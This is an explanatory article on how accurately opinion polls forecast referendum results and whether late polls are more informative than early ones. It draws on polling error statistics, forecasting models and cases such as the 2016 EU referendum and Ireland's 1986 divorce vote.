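# How well opinion polls forecast referendum results, and whether later polls are more informative than earlier ones

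## Referendum polls, predictive intervals and what makes a poll informative

A referendum puts a question directly to the electorate, usually with two possible answers. The change option would alter the present state of affairs, and the status quo option would keep it. In the months before the vote, polling companies ask samples of people which answer they will choose, and forecasters turn the successive results into a prediction with a range of error. The "best guide" to the result can mean several things, so a late poll may be the best guide in one sense but not in another, although most people who follow polls plausibly assume that the last ones are best.

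Several teams have modelled the polls for the British referendum on membership of the European Union, held on 23 June 2016. Leave, the change option, won 51.9% of the vote and Remain, the status quo option, won 48.1%, according to the BBC's *EU Referendum results*. The Electoral Commission, in *National turnout for the EU Referendum is announced* (2016), put turnout at 72.2%.

### What pollsters ask, and what they lack in a referendum

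A voting-intention question follows the ballot paper closely but offers more answers. On the eve of the 2016 vote, the online polling company YouGov (2016) sorted 3,766 adults into Remain, Leave, "would not vote" and "don't know". To produce its headline figure of 51% Remain to 49% Leave, the company weighted the answers by how likely each person was to vote and added the replies to a "squeeze" question, which presses undecided people to say which way they lean.

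Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. They take the targets for age and sex from the census. In British elections, they can also weight to the result of the previous election, which is very useful because it lets them correct a sample that has, for example, too many people who voted Labour last time. Prosser and Mellon (2018), in *The Twilight of the Polls*, a review of polling errors in Britain and the United States, describe weighting to past vote as common British practice.

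Most referendums have no earlier vote on the same question. In *How did the referendum polls get it wrong*, John Curtice (2016) gave this as his main explanation of why the EU vote was hard to poll. Pollsters have years of mistakes to learn from in elections, but none for a one-off vote. They can still weight by party, but party is a weaker guide when the parties' own voters are split. During the campaign, Sturgis and Jennings called the vote a "one-off, cross-party event" in *Can you trust the EU referendum polls*. Curtice also noted that education divided Leave from Remain more sharply than class did, but not all British pollsters routinely recorded it. A sample with the right number of Conservatives but too many graduates would have looked sound while leaning towards Remain.

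Turnout is the other difficulty. A few days before the vote, Ben Lauderdale and Doug Rivers published a model for YouGov that divided the electorate into types by age, education, past vote and so on. For each type they estimated the Leave share, the turnout and the number of people, multiplied the three, and added up the results across types. They took the turnout rates from a survey after the 2015 general election that had checked its respondents against the electoral rolls, because they thought that people predict their own turnout badly and that members of an online panel care more about politics than most. They called this a judgment call and warned that it could make the model wrong, since a referendum may bring out people who skip elections.

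There is some evidence against blaming turnout too much. Branham (2020), in *Just a Difficult Election to Poll*, found little sign that the level of turnout affects polling error in elections, but errors were larger where parties' shares had shifted a lot since the previous election. That fits the argument about missing baselines better than the argument about turnout. However, Lauderdale and Rivers were worried about the mix of people who turn out, and the level of turnout is only a crude measure of that. They also pointed out that, although referendums are harder to poll, careful polling had come close to the result of Scotland's 2014 independence referendum.

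### The undecided, and the shares that newspapers print

Suppose a company interviews 1,000 people about an invented referendum. Of these, 45% answer Yes, 42% answer No and 13% give no voting intention; this last figure is the undecided share. A referendum result has no such category, so the company has to do something with the 13%. The default, according to Prosser and Mellon, is to remove them and recalculate:

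Yes: 45 / (45 + 42) = 51.7%

No: 42 / (45 + 42) = 48.3%

Removing the undecided voters moves Yes from below half to above it and widens its lead from 3 points to 3.4, although nobody has changed their mind. Removing them amounts to assuming that they will either stay at home or split in the same proportions as everyone else. If they all vote and split two to one for No, No wins by 50.7% to 49.3%.

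Anyone comparing a poll with a result therefore has to know whether the poll's shares include undecided respondents and non-voters. TNS-BMRB included both in its final 2016 poll, which had Remain at 41%, Leave at 43% and 16% neither. The British Polling Council, the association of polling companies, declined to calculate an error for it. The 43% figure was 9 points below Leave's actual share. Excluding the 16% raises Leave to 51.2%, less than a point from the result.

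### The margin of error

A random sample differs from its population by chance, and this difference is the sampling error. The margin of error that pollsters publish puts a size on it. In the explanation of Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a margin of 3 points at the 95% level means that if the same survey ran 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people the formula is

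margin on one share = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the invented poll's 45% Yes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000), or 3.1 points. Removing the 130 undecided respondents reduces the sample to 870, so the margin on the recalculated 51.7% widens to 3.3 points.

The lead needs a formula of its own. Fenner, Levene and Loizou (2017), in *A stochastic differential equation approach to the analysis*, of the 2016 polls, use the standard one for two shares from the same sample:

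margin on the lead = 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n )

With 45% and 42% this gives 5.8 points, nearly double the margin on either share, because a sample with too many Yes voters by chance will usually have too few No voters. Treating the two shares as independent gives 4.3 points, which is too small. The 3-point Yes lead is therefore compatible with anything from a No lead of about 3 points to a Yes lead of about 9.

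Comparisons between an early and a late poll are even less certain, because both polls carry sampling error. In an example from Pew Research Center, a candidate's lead grows from 5 points to 8 between two ordinary polls, but the margin of error on that 3-point change is 8 points. One late poll that differs from one early poll is therefore very weak evidence that opinion has moved.

### Opinion today and the result to come

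The range of 45% plus or minus 3 is a confidence interval for opinion on the days of the interviews. A forecast needs a predictive interval, a range meant to contain the future result with a stated probability, such as 95%. The gap between a poll and the result has three parts:

gap = sampling error + other survey error + change between interview and vote

A poll's published margin of error covers only sampling error. It leaves out errors that arise when the pollster cannot reach some people, when others decline to answer, and when the pollster wrongly guesses who will vote. Much of this is shared polling error, which pushes most polls of a campaign in the same direction, so averaging the polls does not remove it. The error from wrong guesses about who will vote tends to grow with lead time, the number of days between the poll and the vote.

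The best measurements of total polling error come from American elections. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level contests with the results. The typical error on a candidate's share was 3.5 points, about twice what the usual margins imply, and the error shared by polls of the same contest averaged about 2 points. If the invented poll came from the last three weeks of a campaign and referendum polls behaved like these, the 95% predictive interval for Yes would be 51.7% plus or minus about 7 points, or roughly 45% to 59%. The second assumption is generous, because pollsters have much less information to work with in a referendum.

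Commentators have turned this finding into a rule of thumb. Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) reports that the real margin of error is often about double the reported one. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* finds that about 23% of 10,443 American polls since 1998 fell outside their theoretical margin, against an expected 5%. The rule describes ordinary polls on average but does not work as a correction to any particular poll. *Survey Statistics: Total Margin of Error II* (2026) explains that a small, carefully drawn random sample has a large reported margin but often a small total error, while a huge sample of volunteers may have a small reported margin and a large total error. The company Populus interviewed 4,740 people online just before the EU referendum and overstated Remain by 7 points. Its sampling margin works out at 1.4 points,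 so doubling it to 2.8 would have covered less than half of the error.

It is easy to confuse an interval for current opinion with a predictive interval for the result. Lauderdale and Rivers gave Leave 51%, with a 95% chance of a result between 48% and 53%. They worded this as a prediction, but based it on opinion over the previous two weeks and turnout patterns from 2015. They warned that the range "only captures some forms of uncertainty" and that they could do little about people who changed their minds at the last minute. The result fell inside the range, which counts in the model's favour but is little evidence of whether the range was wide enough.

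### Ways of scoring a forecast

To judge that, we need to know the coverage of such ranges, which is the proportion, over many votes, that contain what they were meant to contain. Ranges labelled 95% should have coverage of about 95%. In the data of Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, the standard margins contained the result for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of governor polls and 88% of presidential polls.

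Mean absolute error ignores the ranges and looks only at the central figures. It is the average distance between the polls and the result, with the direction of each miss disregarded:

mean absolute error = ( |p₁ − f| + |p₂ − f| + … + |pₙ − f| ) / n

Here each p is one poll's figure for an option, and f is that option's share of the actual vote. Many papers instead use the root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging and so gives large ones more weight. The crudest measure is whether the poll had the winning side ahead.

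These scores can disagree completely. The table shows three forecasts of an invented referendum in which Yes gets 49% and loses.

| Forecast for Yes | 95% range | Absolute error | Result in range? | Right winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 47% to 55% | 2 points | Yes | No |
| 42% | 39% to 45% | 7 points | No | Yes |
| 48% | 47.5% to 48.5% | 1 point | No | Yes |

Of the three forecasts, only the forecast of 51% included an adequate estimate of its uncertainty, though most newspapers would call it the one that failed.

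The final polls before the 2016 EU referendum show the same thing. The British Polling Council assessed seven polls that did at least some of their interviewing in the last four days. Their average error on Remain was 4.3 points, and one of the seven had Leave ahead. Three were within 3 points of the result, but two of those, from Survation and YouGov, had the wrong winner.

The public remembers whether polls picked the winner, but Prosser and Mellon think this is a poor way to judge them. They list nine British general elections between 1945 and 2017 in which the polls missed the gap between Conservatives and Labour by 5 points or more. Only the three in which the polls had the wrong winner (1970, 1992 and 2015) are remembered as polling misses. In France in 2017, the polls were about 10 points out on Emmanuel Macron's margin of victory, yet members of a House of Lords committee held them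 up as an example to British pollsters.

Coverage cannot be measured on one vote, and this weakness matters a good deal for referendums. Prosser and Mellon imagine three forecasters before the toss of a fair coin, one giving heads a 50% chance, one 99% and one 1%. After the toss, one of the two overconfident forecasters will look the most accurate. A hundred polls of one referendum do not solve the problem, because they all forecast the same result and most of them share the same error. If that error is large, nearly all their ranges will miss the result.

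### Three meanings of "more informative"

Fenner and colleagues end their study of the 2016 polls by endorsing the adage that "the later polls are more informative than the earlier ones". They put a 95% interval around each poll in the later two thirds of the series and checked whether the actual Leave share fell inside it. It did for about 14% of those polls, and for 70% of the last 20. That is an improvement, but the adage can mean at least three different things, and this test is relevant to only some of them.

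In the simplest sense, later polls are more informative if their average error is smaller. Researchers can test this by grouping polls by lead time, ideally across many elections or referendums, and checking whether the mean absolute error falls as the vote approaches. The error can fall for part of a campaign and then level off. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found larger errors early in American campaigns but little difference between polls taken a month before the vote and those taken a week before.

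In a more demanding sense, later polls are more informative if they allow narrower intervals that still have correct coverage. A forecaster might need 10 points either side three months out and only 6 in the last week, with each range containing the result 95% of the time. Coverage matters because a forecaster can publish a narrower range without having better information. The rise from 14% to 70% shows the polls' Leave figures getting closer to the result, but it doesn't show correct coverage, because 70% is well below 95%. In their study of American polls, *Election polls are 95% confident but only 60% accurate*, Kotak and Moore (2023) planned separate analyses of how the size of the miss and the rate of "hits" related to the days remaining.

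The last meaning is new information, which can be measured by comparing a forecast that uses every poll up to, say, a week before the vote with one that also includes the final week's polls. If the second forecast is no better, the late polls were redundant, however accurate they were. For example, suppose opinion has not moved all year, sampling error is the only error, and 20 polls of 1,000 people already exist. Another poll of the same size on the last day has the same expected error as the first poll, and adding it to the average reduces the average's standard error by about 2%.

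A late poll can also be more accurate than earlier ones and still add no new information. Sturgis and Jennings saw signs in the 2016 campaign of herding, in which companies adjust their methods in ways that bring their figures closer to everyone else's. If a company moved its final figure to the average of the published polls, that figure might well be closer to the result than its spring figure was, but a forecaster who already had the average would learn nothing from it.

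## Why a later poll should say more, and when it need not

A poll can differ from the result because of sampling error, other survey error, and changes in opinion between the poll and the vote. Only the change in opinion has to shrink as the vote approaches, so how much more accurate a late poll is depends on how large that change is compared with the other two errors.

### What waiting removes from the error

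In another invented referendum, opinion follows a random walk, so each day's Yes share is the previous day's share plus an unpredictable step. The steps have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so about two thirds are smaller than that. Each poll interviews 1,000 people. All the polls also share an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, roughly the size that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found in American state contests. Nobody knows the direction of this error before the vote.

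If the three parts are independent of one another, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. With T days to go and opinion near 50%, in squared percentage points:

variance of the error = 0.3² × T + (50 × 50) / 1,000 + 2²

The square root of the total is the typical error of a forecast that repeats the poll. The last column gives the typical error when the forecast repeats the average of ten polls from the same day.

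| Days to vote | Opinion change (variance) | Sampling (variance) | Shared error (variance) | Typical error, one poll | Typical error, ten polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 30 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 7 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 2.7 points | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 2.6 points | 2.1 points |

If opinion change were the only source of error, a poll's error would fall from 3 points at 100 days to 0.8 at seven and 0.3 on the last day. But sampling and shared error add 6.5 to the variance at every lead time. Going from 100 days to seven therefore cuts the error of a single poll by 1.3 points, and waiting six more days cuts it by only another 0.1. Each day of waiting removes 0.09 from the variance, and by the last week very little of the variance due to opinion change is left.

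Averaging ten polls divides the sampling variance by ten but leaves the shared error unchanged. Nor does averaging polls from the same day account for later changes in opinion. The average of ten polls taken 100 days before the vote is therefore still less accurate than a single poll from the last week. Within the last week, however, the average of ten polls taken seven days before the vote is more accurate than one poll taken on the eve.

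The shared error matters less to someone who only wants to know which way opinion is moving. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues point out that a constant error cancels out in a comparison of polls from two dates, so late polls can correctly show a swing towards Yes and still put the wrong side ahead.

After a vote, it is hard to tell whether opinion changed late or the polls shared an error. Suppose 10% of respondents were undecided and nearly all voted No. One analyst will call this a late change of opinion, and another will say the pollsters should have allocated the undecided voters better. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the unusually large bias in the 2016 US presidential polls to the high number of undecided voters.

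The split also depends on what the analyst assumes about movement. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, fitted a model much like the invented one to American presidential and Senate polls, with an extra variance term for differences between surveys. They modelled opinion as a random walk backwards from the known result. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had allowed only for a straight-line trend, so any sudden late swing counted as polling error. Compared with the random walk, the straight line made the estimated shared errors about 10% more extreme in presidential contests and 25% in Senate contests. In Florida in 2016, for example, opinion moved late towards Donald Trump and the last polls were fairly accurate. As Tierney and Volfovsky added more old polls, the less flexible models indicated with increasing certainty that the polls had overstated Hillary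 Clinton's support.

The polls still shared an error under the random walk, overstating the Democrats by about 2 points in both 2016 and 2020. Before a vote, the polls alone cannot reveal such an error, because they all contain it. In *Hierarchical model for forecasting the outcomes of binary referenda*, Wiśniowski, Bijak and colleagues (2018) had to assume that the polling companies' leans average zero, which they call a strong assumption.

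### How much weight the newest poll deserves

A forecaster who already has an estimate of opinion and then sees a new poll can take a weighted average of the two. Let V be the variance of the old estimate as a guide to opinion today, R the sampling variance of the new poll, and w the weight on the new poll. The shared error drops out, because it is the same in both and no choice of weight can reduce it. The variance of the average is

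w² × R + (1 − w)² × V

This is smallest when

w = V / (V + R)

The less reliable the old estimate is, the more weight the new poll gets. Under a random walk, the old estimate becomes less reliable every day because V grows by the variance of one daily step. The Kalman filter repeats this calculation for every new poll. It increases V for the days that have passed, computes w, takes the weighted average, and uses the result, with its smaller variance, as the old estimate for the next poll.

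One update is easy to do by hand. A poll of 1,000 people had Yes at 48%, with a variance of 2.5. Thirty days later, V has grown to 2.5 + 30 × 0.09 = 5.2. A new poll of the same size has Yes at 52%, so

w = 5.2 / (5.2 + 2.5) = 0.68

new estimate = 48 + 0.68 × (52 − 48) = 50.7%

new variance = (1 − 0.68) × 5.2 = 1.7

Combining the two polls gives a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the new poll alone. The month-old poll should still get about a third of the weight.

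The newest poll counts for much less when there are more earlier polls. If the old estimate is an average of ten polls from a week ago, V is 0.25 + 0.63 = 0.88 and the new poll gets a weight of 26%. If one poll has appeared every day for a long time, the weight settles at 17%. Each older poll then counts 83% as much as the one after it, and polls more than two weeks old together get about 7% of the weight. In that daily series, a forecaster who stopped reading polls eight days before the vote would have a typical error of 2.27 points, including shared error. The last seven polls would add a little new information, reducing that error to 2.13 points.

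The latest poll should count far more than earlier ones when polls are rare, when its sample is very large, or when opinion is moving fast. With daily steps of 1 point instead of 0.3, its weight in the daily series rises from 17% to 46%. If a scandal could plausibly have shifted opinion by 3 points overnight, the forecaster should add 9 to V for that day, which gives the first poll afterwards a weight of 79%. If little has happened and there are plenty of recent polls, the average is better than the latest poll alone.

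House effects are a further reason to distrust a single late poll, because its figure includes the polling company's lean. Simon Jackman's 2005 model, one of those on which Tierney and Volfovsky build, pools polls by treating opinion as a random walk and estimates a separate lean for each company. The forecaster also has to estimate the size of the walk's daily steps from the same noisy polls. Too large an estimate makes the forecast follow sampling error, while too small an estimate makes it react late to a real swing.

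### Opinion that returns to a long-run level

Under a random walk, the best forecast of the result is the current level of opinion, however far away the vote is. Mean reversion gives a different answer. Here opinion has a long-run mean m, and after any departure it closes part of the gap each day at a rate k. If x is the latest value, the forecast for T days ahead is

forecast = m + exp(−kT) × (x − m)

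Suppose Yes stands at 51%, its long-run mean is 45%, and k is 0.02 per day, so half of any gap between them closes in about 35 days. With 100 days to go, exp(−kT) is 0.14 and the forecast is 45.8%, close to the long-run mean. The forecast is 50.2% a week before the vote and 50.9% on the last day. The latest reading and the long-run mean get equal weight about 35 days before the vote. Any earlier than that, the mean gets more weight than the latest reading, even if that reading has no sampling error.

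Mean reversion also limits how far opinion can wander. With the same daily steps of 0.3 points, the variance of opinion change is

0.3² × (1 − exp(−2kT)) / (2k)

Over 100 days this model gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points, half that of the random walk. Over seven days it gives 0.7 points and the random walk gives 0.8. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal three months before the vote but hardly at all in the last week.

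This advantage depends on knowing m. If the forecaster's estimate of m has a standard deviation of 3 points, that uncertainty adds 6.7 to the variance at 100 days, which brings the standard deviation at that point back to 3.0 points, the same as under the random walk.

Real poll series seem to fall between the two models. Nielsen and Shibaev (2016), in *Forecasting daily political opinion polls using the fractionally cointegrated VAR model*, analysed 1,227 daily YouGov polls of British party support between the elections of 2010 and 2015. They estimated a parameter that is 1 for a random walk and 0 for a series in which shocks fade quickly. The estimates for the three main parties ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, which means that shocks fade, but much more slowly than the exponential formula implies. The usual explanation is that polls combine committed voters, who give nearly the same answer every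 time, with floating voters, whose answers depend little on their previous ones, so the total behaves like neither group.

Nielsen and Shibaev's model beat a standard alternative by the widest margin, up to 20%, when it forecast 15 to 50 working days ahead. That fits the arithmetic above, although they were forecasting later polls, not votes. A referendum campaign of a few months also provides a much shorter series for estimating how fast shocks fade.

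### Gelman and King's puzzle

The best-known argument for mean reversion comes from American presidential elections. In *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls so Variable*, Gelman and King (1993) asked why polls swing so much during campaigns whose results political scientists can predict months ahead to within a few points. In 1988 the Democrat Michael Dukakis led by 17 points at one stage but lost by 8. Yet an early September forecast from Steven Rosenstone's model, which used economic and political data but no polls of the two candidates, missed the national vote by only 0.2 points. National polls at the time missed by an average of 2.8 points.

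Gelman and King, in *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, examined rival explanations for the swings in the polls. Sampling error, at about 4 points, was too small to explain swings of 10 or 20. Question wording changed the number of undecided respondents but had little effect on the balance between the candidates. They also checked whether people stopped stating a preference when their candidate was doing badly. If so, the undecided share should have risen among Republicans while it fell among Democrats, but it moved in the same direction in both groups.

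Their own tentative explanation was that voters have "enlightened preferences", meaning the choices they would make if they knew enough about the candidates and their own interests. Few voters bother to find out in July, but most answer pollsters anyway. During the campaign they learn where the candidates stand, and their answers move towards the choice one would have predicted from party, ideology and the economy. Voters need the campaign for this, but its details have little effect on the result if both sides are about equally strong.

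If ideology predicts votes better in November than in June, the campaign may have revealed existing preferences or persuaded people to care about ideology. To address this, Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, took the weights of party, ideology, race, religion and other characteristics from one election and applied them to polls during the next. The new campaign could not have created these weights, because they came from an earlier election with other candidates. On a scale where 1 means the old weights apply in full, the fit rose from 0.67 to 0.79 during the 2000 campaign, from 0.81 to 0.98 in 2004 and from 0.70 to 0.95 in 2008.

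This is good evidence that campaigns pull voters towards predictable positions, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else. In *What Does “Do Campaigns Matter?” Mean?*, an earlier test on the 2000 election, Bafumi, Gelman and Park (2004) acknowledged that the missing 20% could be characteristics they had not measured or real effects of the campaign. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues, including Gelman, also cite later evidence that partly supports the explanation that people go quiet: supporters of the trailing candidate are less likely to respond to polls at all. The 1993 test covered people who took part and gave no preference, so it would have missed those who never took part. Some of the swings may therefore be changes in who answers, and a forecaster should discount these even more heavily than real but temporary changes of mind.

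The argument applies only partly to referendums. Voters in a long, heavily covered referendum presumably learn during the campaign too, and their early answers may be just as poorly informed. But Gelman and King expected their kind of forecast to fail where one side's campaign is much stronger, and they gave ballot referendums as an example of contests in which money affects the result. Kaplan and colleagues expected much less stability in nonpartisan and low-salience contests.

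A bigger problem is that nobody knows the level to which opinion is supposed to return. Presidential forecasters estimate it from a long run of past elections. Wiśniowski and colleagues note that Scotland's 2014 independence vote had no direct precedent, so forecasters had no data on how the economy or anything else affects such a choice. Britain's 2016 vote did have a precedent, the 1975 referendum in which 67% voted to stay in the European Communities. A forecaster who used it as the long-run mean would have put Leave at 33%, 19 points too low. Even if referendum opinion does settle towards some natural level, late polls may be the first good evidence of that level, which would make them more valuable than in a presidential election.

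### Why a forecast should not drift when polls do

A predictable movement in the polls does not justify a predictable movement in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives Yes a 60% chance today and expects to give it 70% next week. Whatever reason there is to expect the rise is available now, so the probability should already be 70%. A coherent forecast probability satisfies

expected value of tomorrow's probability, given what is known today = today's probability

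Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. The probability can still move a lot. If tomorrow's poll is equally likely to raise it from 60% to 68% or lower it to 52%, the average is still 60%.

In the mean-reverting example, the polls can drift while the forecast stays the same. With Yes at 51% and 100 days to go, the forecast was 45.8%. The forecaster expects the polls to fall to 47.2% after 50 days, and putting that figure into the formula with the remaining 50 days gives 45.8% again. The forecast changes only if the polls depart from the expected decline. According to Kaplan and colleagues, journalists often treat the polls themselves as unpredictable, perhaps by a mistaken analogy with share prices.

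Gelman and King applied the same reasoning to voters. Support for the Republican candidate rose after every Republican convention from 1964 to 1992 and fell after all but one of the Democratic ones. Conventions contain almost no surprises, so a voter who looked ahead would have adjusted beforehand. They concluded that early answers to pollsters are "irrational" in this narrow sense. A forecaster who raises a candidate's chances after each convention makes the same mistake.

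Greater certainty near the vote is not a drift of this kind. In the random-walk example, if a single poll has Yes at 52%, the chance that Yes wins is 69% when the poll is taken 100 days before the vote, 77% at seven days and 78% at one day. The chance rises this way only if Yes stays at 52%, and opinion is as likely to move down as up in the meantime.

The property also gives a rough test for overreaction. Changes in a coherent probability are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up. For a forecast that starts at 50% and must finish at 0 or 100%, the squared changes should total 0.5², or 0.25, on average. A move of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so a forecaster should make no more than about six such moves per campaign on average. A single campaign can exceed this by chance, but a forecaster who exceeds it regularly is mistaking noise for information.

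### Herding

The calculations for averages assumed that each company publishes what it found, but companies that herd move their figures towards those of other polls. Suppose ten companies each interview 1,000 people, and each then moves its figure halfway to the average of all ten. The typical spread among them falls from 1.6 points to 0.8. Each poll becomes more accurate because its figure now partly reflects the other companies' interviews, and its typical error just before the vote falls from 2.6 points to about 2.2. But the average does not change and still contains all of the shared error, so anyone who takes the closer agreement as a sign that the average is more accurate will be too confident.

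Herding towards published polls does more damage. If the first company is 3 points too high by chance and nine others publish the midpoint between their own result and the first one, the average keeps 1.65 points of that error. With independent polls it would keep 0.3. Herding also understates a real late swing. If opinion moves 3 points in the final week and a company pulls its figure halfway back to the old average, its poll shows a swing of only 1.5 points. The last polls would then contain less new information than readers might expect from their dates.

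Polls that agree more closely than random sampling allows can be a sign of herding, although some legitimate weighting also reduces the spread. In an earlier draft of their study of American state contests, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a typical spread of about 2.5 points among polls of the same contest, compared with the 2 points implied by most published margins. They concluded that any herding had a smaller effect than the differences between surveys. However, herding may have reduced a larger spread to 2.5 points. The test also combined three weeks of polls, so some of the spread could come from changes in opinion during that time. When Tierney and Volfovsky let opinion move freely in their model, their margins for the extra variation in presidential polls were a third to a half as large as those from the straight-line model, which leaves less excess spread as evidence against herding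 than the earlier figures suggest.

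## How voters change and make up their minds during a referendum campaign

How far opinion can move before a vote depends on how many people change sides and how many decide at the last moment. Ordinary polls measure this badly because each one questions different people, so a series of them shows only net change. If 5% of voters move from Yes to No while another 5% move from No to Yes, the polls show no change. A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly and can detect both movements.

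### Switching sides and deciding late

The British Election Study, an academic survey, ran an internet panel during the 2016 EU referendum campaign. It questioned about 30,900 people between 14 April and 4 May, a random sample of the panel each day from 6 May to 22 June, and panel members again after the vote. Fisher and Renwick (2018), in *The UK’s referendum on EU membership of June 2016*, looked at those who answered in the last fortnight of the campaign. Since April, 4% of them had moved from Remain to Leave and 2% from Leave to Remain, so about 6% had switched sides, for a net gain to Leave of 2 points.

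People who were still undecided in that fortnight and then voted split 53 to 47 for Remain. If they made up a tenth of all voters, Remain's share was only 0.3 points higher than it would have been with an even split.

The panel probably understates how much people changed their minds. About half of those who answered in April and again during the campaign had also completed all six earlier questionnaires, and people that interested in politics tend to form opinions early. Telephone polls showed a much larger fall in support for Remain over the same two months.

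Irish voters seem to have decided far later than British voters did when they rejected two constitutional amendments in March 2024. The first, which would have widened the definition of the family beyond marriage, won 32% of the vote. The second, which would have replaced a passage on women's role in the home with a recognition of care, won 26%. For its *Care and Family Pre-Referendum Data Report 2024* (2024), the polling company RED C surveyed 1,000 adults in the two weeks after the vote. Of those who had voted, 52% said they had made up their minds on the family amendment in the last week, 17% of them on the day itself. On care, the figures were 54% and 19%. Such recollections are unreliable, since someone who leaned No for a month may recall only the day they stopped hesitating. But the difference from Britain is too large for bad memory to explain all of it. Britons had argued about Europe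 for decades, whereas a month before the Irish vote, 53% of the 1,200 adults in The Irish Times' *Yes campaign in the lead but signs referendum campaign likely to tighten* (2024) said they knew "hardly anything at all" about the proposals.

### When opinion is volatile

The Canadian political scientist Lawrence LeDuc has the best-known explanation of why opinion moves more in some referendum campaigns than in others. It moves most when the issue is new to voters, when parties split or send conflicting signals, and when voters start with weak attitudes. Voters in these campaigns have to learn about the question as they go and take advice from whomever they trust. Opinion is more settled when the question fits an old division and voters already know which side they are on.

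According to Lynch (2018), in *Explaining the outcome of rejected referendums*, a research note for the Irish parliament, LeDuc compared 23 referendum campaigns in 14 jurisdictions and found volatility nearly twice as high as in elections. Support for the proposal fell in most of them. Later writers turned this into "LeDuc's Law", a general drift towards the status quo, but Fisher and Renwick point out that LeDuc stated no such law and stressed how unpredictable the changes were. Volatility is a reason for forecasters to widen the range around an early poll, but they would need a consistent drift to justify moving the centre of that range as well.

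Weak attitudes may do more than split parties to make voters change their minds during a campaign. Ireland's 2002 abortion referendum had a complicated proposal, contradictory legal and medical arguments, and divisions within the parties. Lynch nevertheless found no sign of much volatility, because most voters had belonged to conservative, liberal or pragmatic camps since the early 1990s. Lynch inferred this from earlier surveys and constituency results, and no survey after the 2002 vote was detailed enough to check it.

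Daily interviews in Switzerland and California also show some learning during campaigns. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion in Direct Democracy Campaigns* (Petitpas and Sciarini, 2025) covers two Swiss votes of June 2023, on a minimum corporate tax and a climate law, and two Californian votes of November 2022 on sports betting. The interviews, with 2,408 people in Switzerland and 1,624 in California, were spread over the last 40 days of the campaigns. Each person rated three arguments for the measure and three against, without being told who had made them, and then gave a voting intention. In all four campaigns, the share of people whose voting intention matched their own view of the arguments rose as the vote approached, and the increase was larger in Switzerland.

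This is close to Gelman and King's idea of voters finding their way to "enlightened preferences", and it gives late polls an advantage, because answers that fit a person's other views are presumably less likely to change. Late polls also include more people who have already voted and so cannot change their vote. A third of the Swiss respondents and a quarter of the Californians had already voted by post when interviewed. But the learning was patchy, and on the eve of the Californian votes most answers about what the respondent's own party recommended were still wrong. Because each person gave only one interview during the campaign, the study cannot show how many switched.

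### The Irish divorce vote of 1986

In 1986 the Irish government proposed lifting the constitutional ban on divorce where a marriage had broken down for five years. The Echo's *30 years on* reports that an April poll found 57% for lifting the ban, 36% against and 7% with no opinion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Divorce vote shakes Irish government and its ties with neighbors* gives a poll from the end of April as 61% to 39%, which matches the Echo's figures if the 7% are excluded. On 26 June, 63.5% voted No and 36.5% voted Yes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Irish Vote Overwhelmingly Against Move to Lift Ban on Divorce*. Excluding those with no opinion, support had fallen by about 25 points in eight weeks.

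The political scientists R. Darcy and Michael Laver studied the collapse in 1990, using surveys by the company MRBI. According to Lynch's summary, they found that turnout, party, age and class did not explain it. Support fell in nearly every group, though somewhat more among women and in the cities. They inferred the most likely cause from two questions that MRBI had asked in February: 77% said the law should permit divorce in some cases, but only 52% wanted to remove the ban from the constitution. About a quarter of the public therefore supported divorce in principle but not the amendment. The No campaign worked on these "soft yes" voters, arguing that husbands would abandon their wives and then have second families to support. The other parties had declared themselves neutral, so many voters had no party to reassure them.

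When MRBI asked both questions again in October, four months after the defeat, 70% would permit divorce in some cases and 51% would remove the ban, much as in February. Darcy and Laver concluded that the campaign had caused a strong but short-lived shift. If they are right, mean reversion did occur, but opinion returned to its long-run level only after the vote. A forecast based on the February poll, in which 55% of decided respondents favoured removing the ban, would have been almost 19 points too high. It is also possible that some people never changed their minds, and meant in both February and October that they would accept some amendment other than the one on offer.

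Support also fell before Ireland voted on divorce again in November 1995. The Journal reports that more than 70% supported the change six months before the vote, but it passed by fewer than 10,000 votes out of 1.6 million. This time the main parties backed the proposal and voluntary groups campaigned hard for it, but support still fell, as Keenan (2019) describes in *The divorce referendum*. Party unity was evidently not enough to keep less committed supporters.

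### Why support for change often fades

Renwick (2014), in *Don't trust your poll lead*, extended LeDuc's collection to 34 referendums and compared polls taken up to a month before each vote with the result. Support for the change option was lower in the result than in the polls in 23 cases and higher in 11. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would be 23 or more falls about 3% of the time. But nine of the 34 votes were Irish, and some of the gaps may be polling error.

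Renwick argues that a reform can sound attractive to people who have not thought about it, but that their doubts grow once they start paying attention. Those who remain unsure then vote for the status quo because its effects are familiar. Kellner (2016), in *Don't celebrate too soon, Brexiters*, added that telling a pollster you support change has no consequences, so some people use the answer to protest, then draw back when the choice becomes real.

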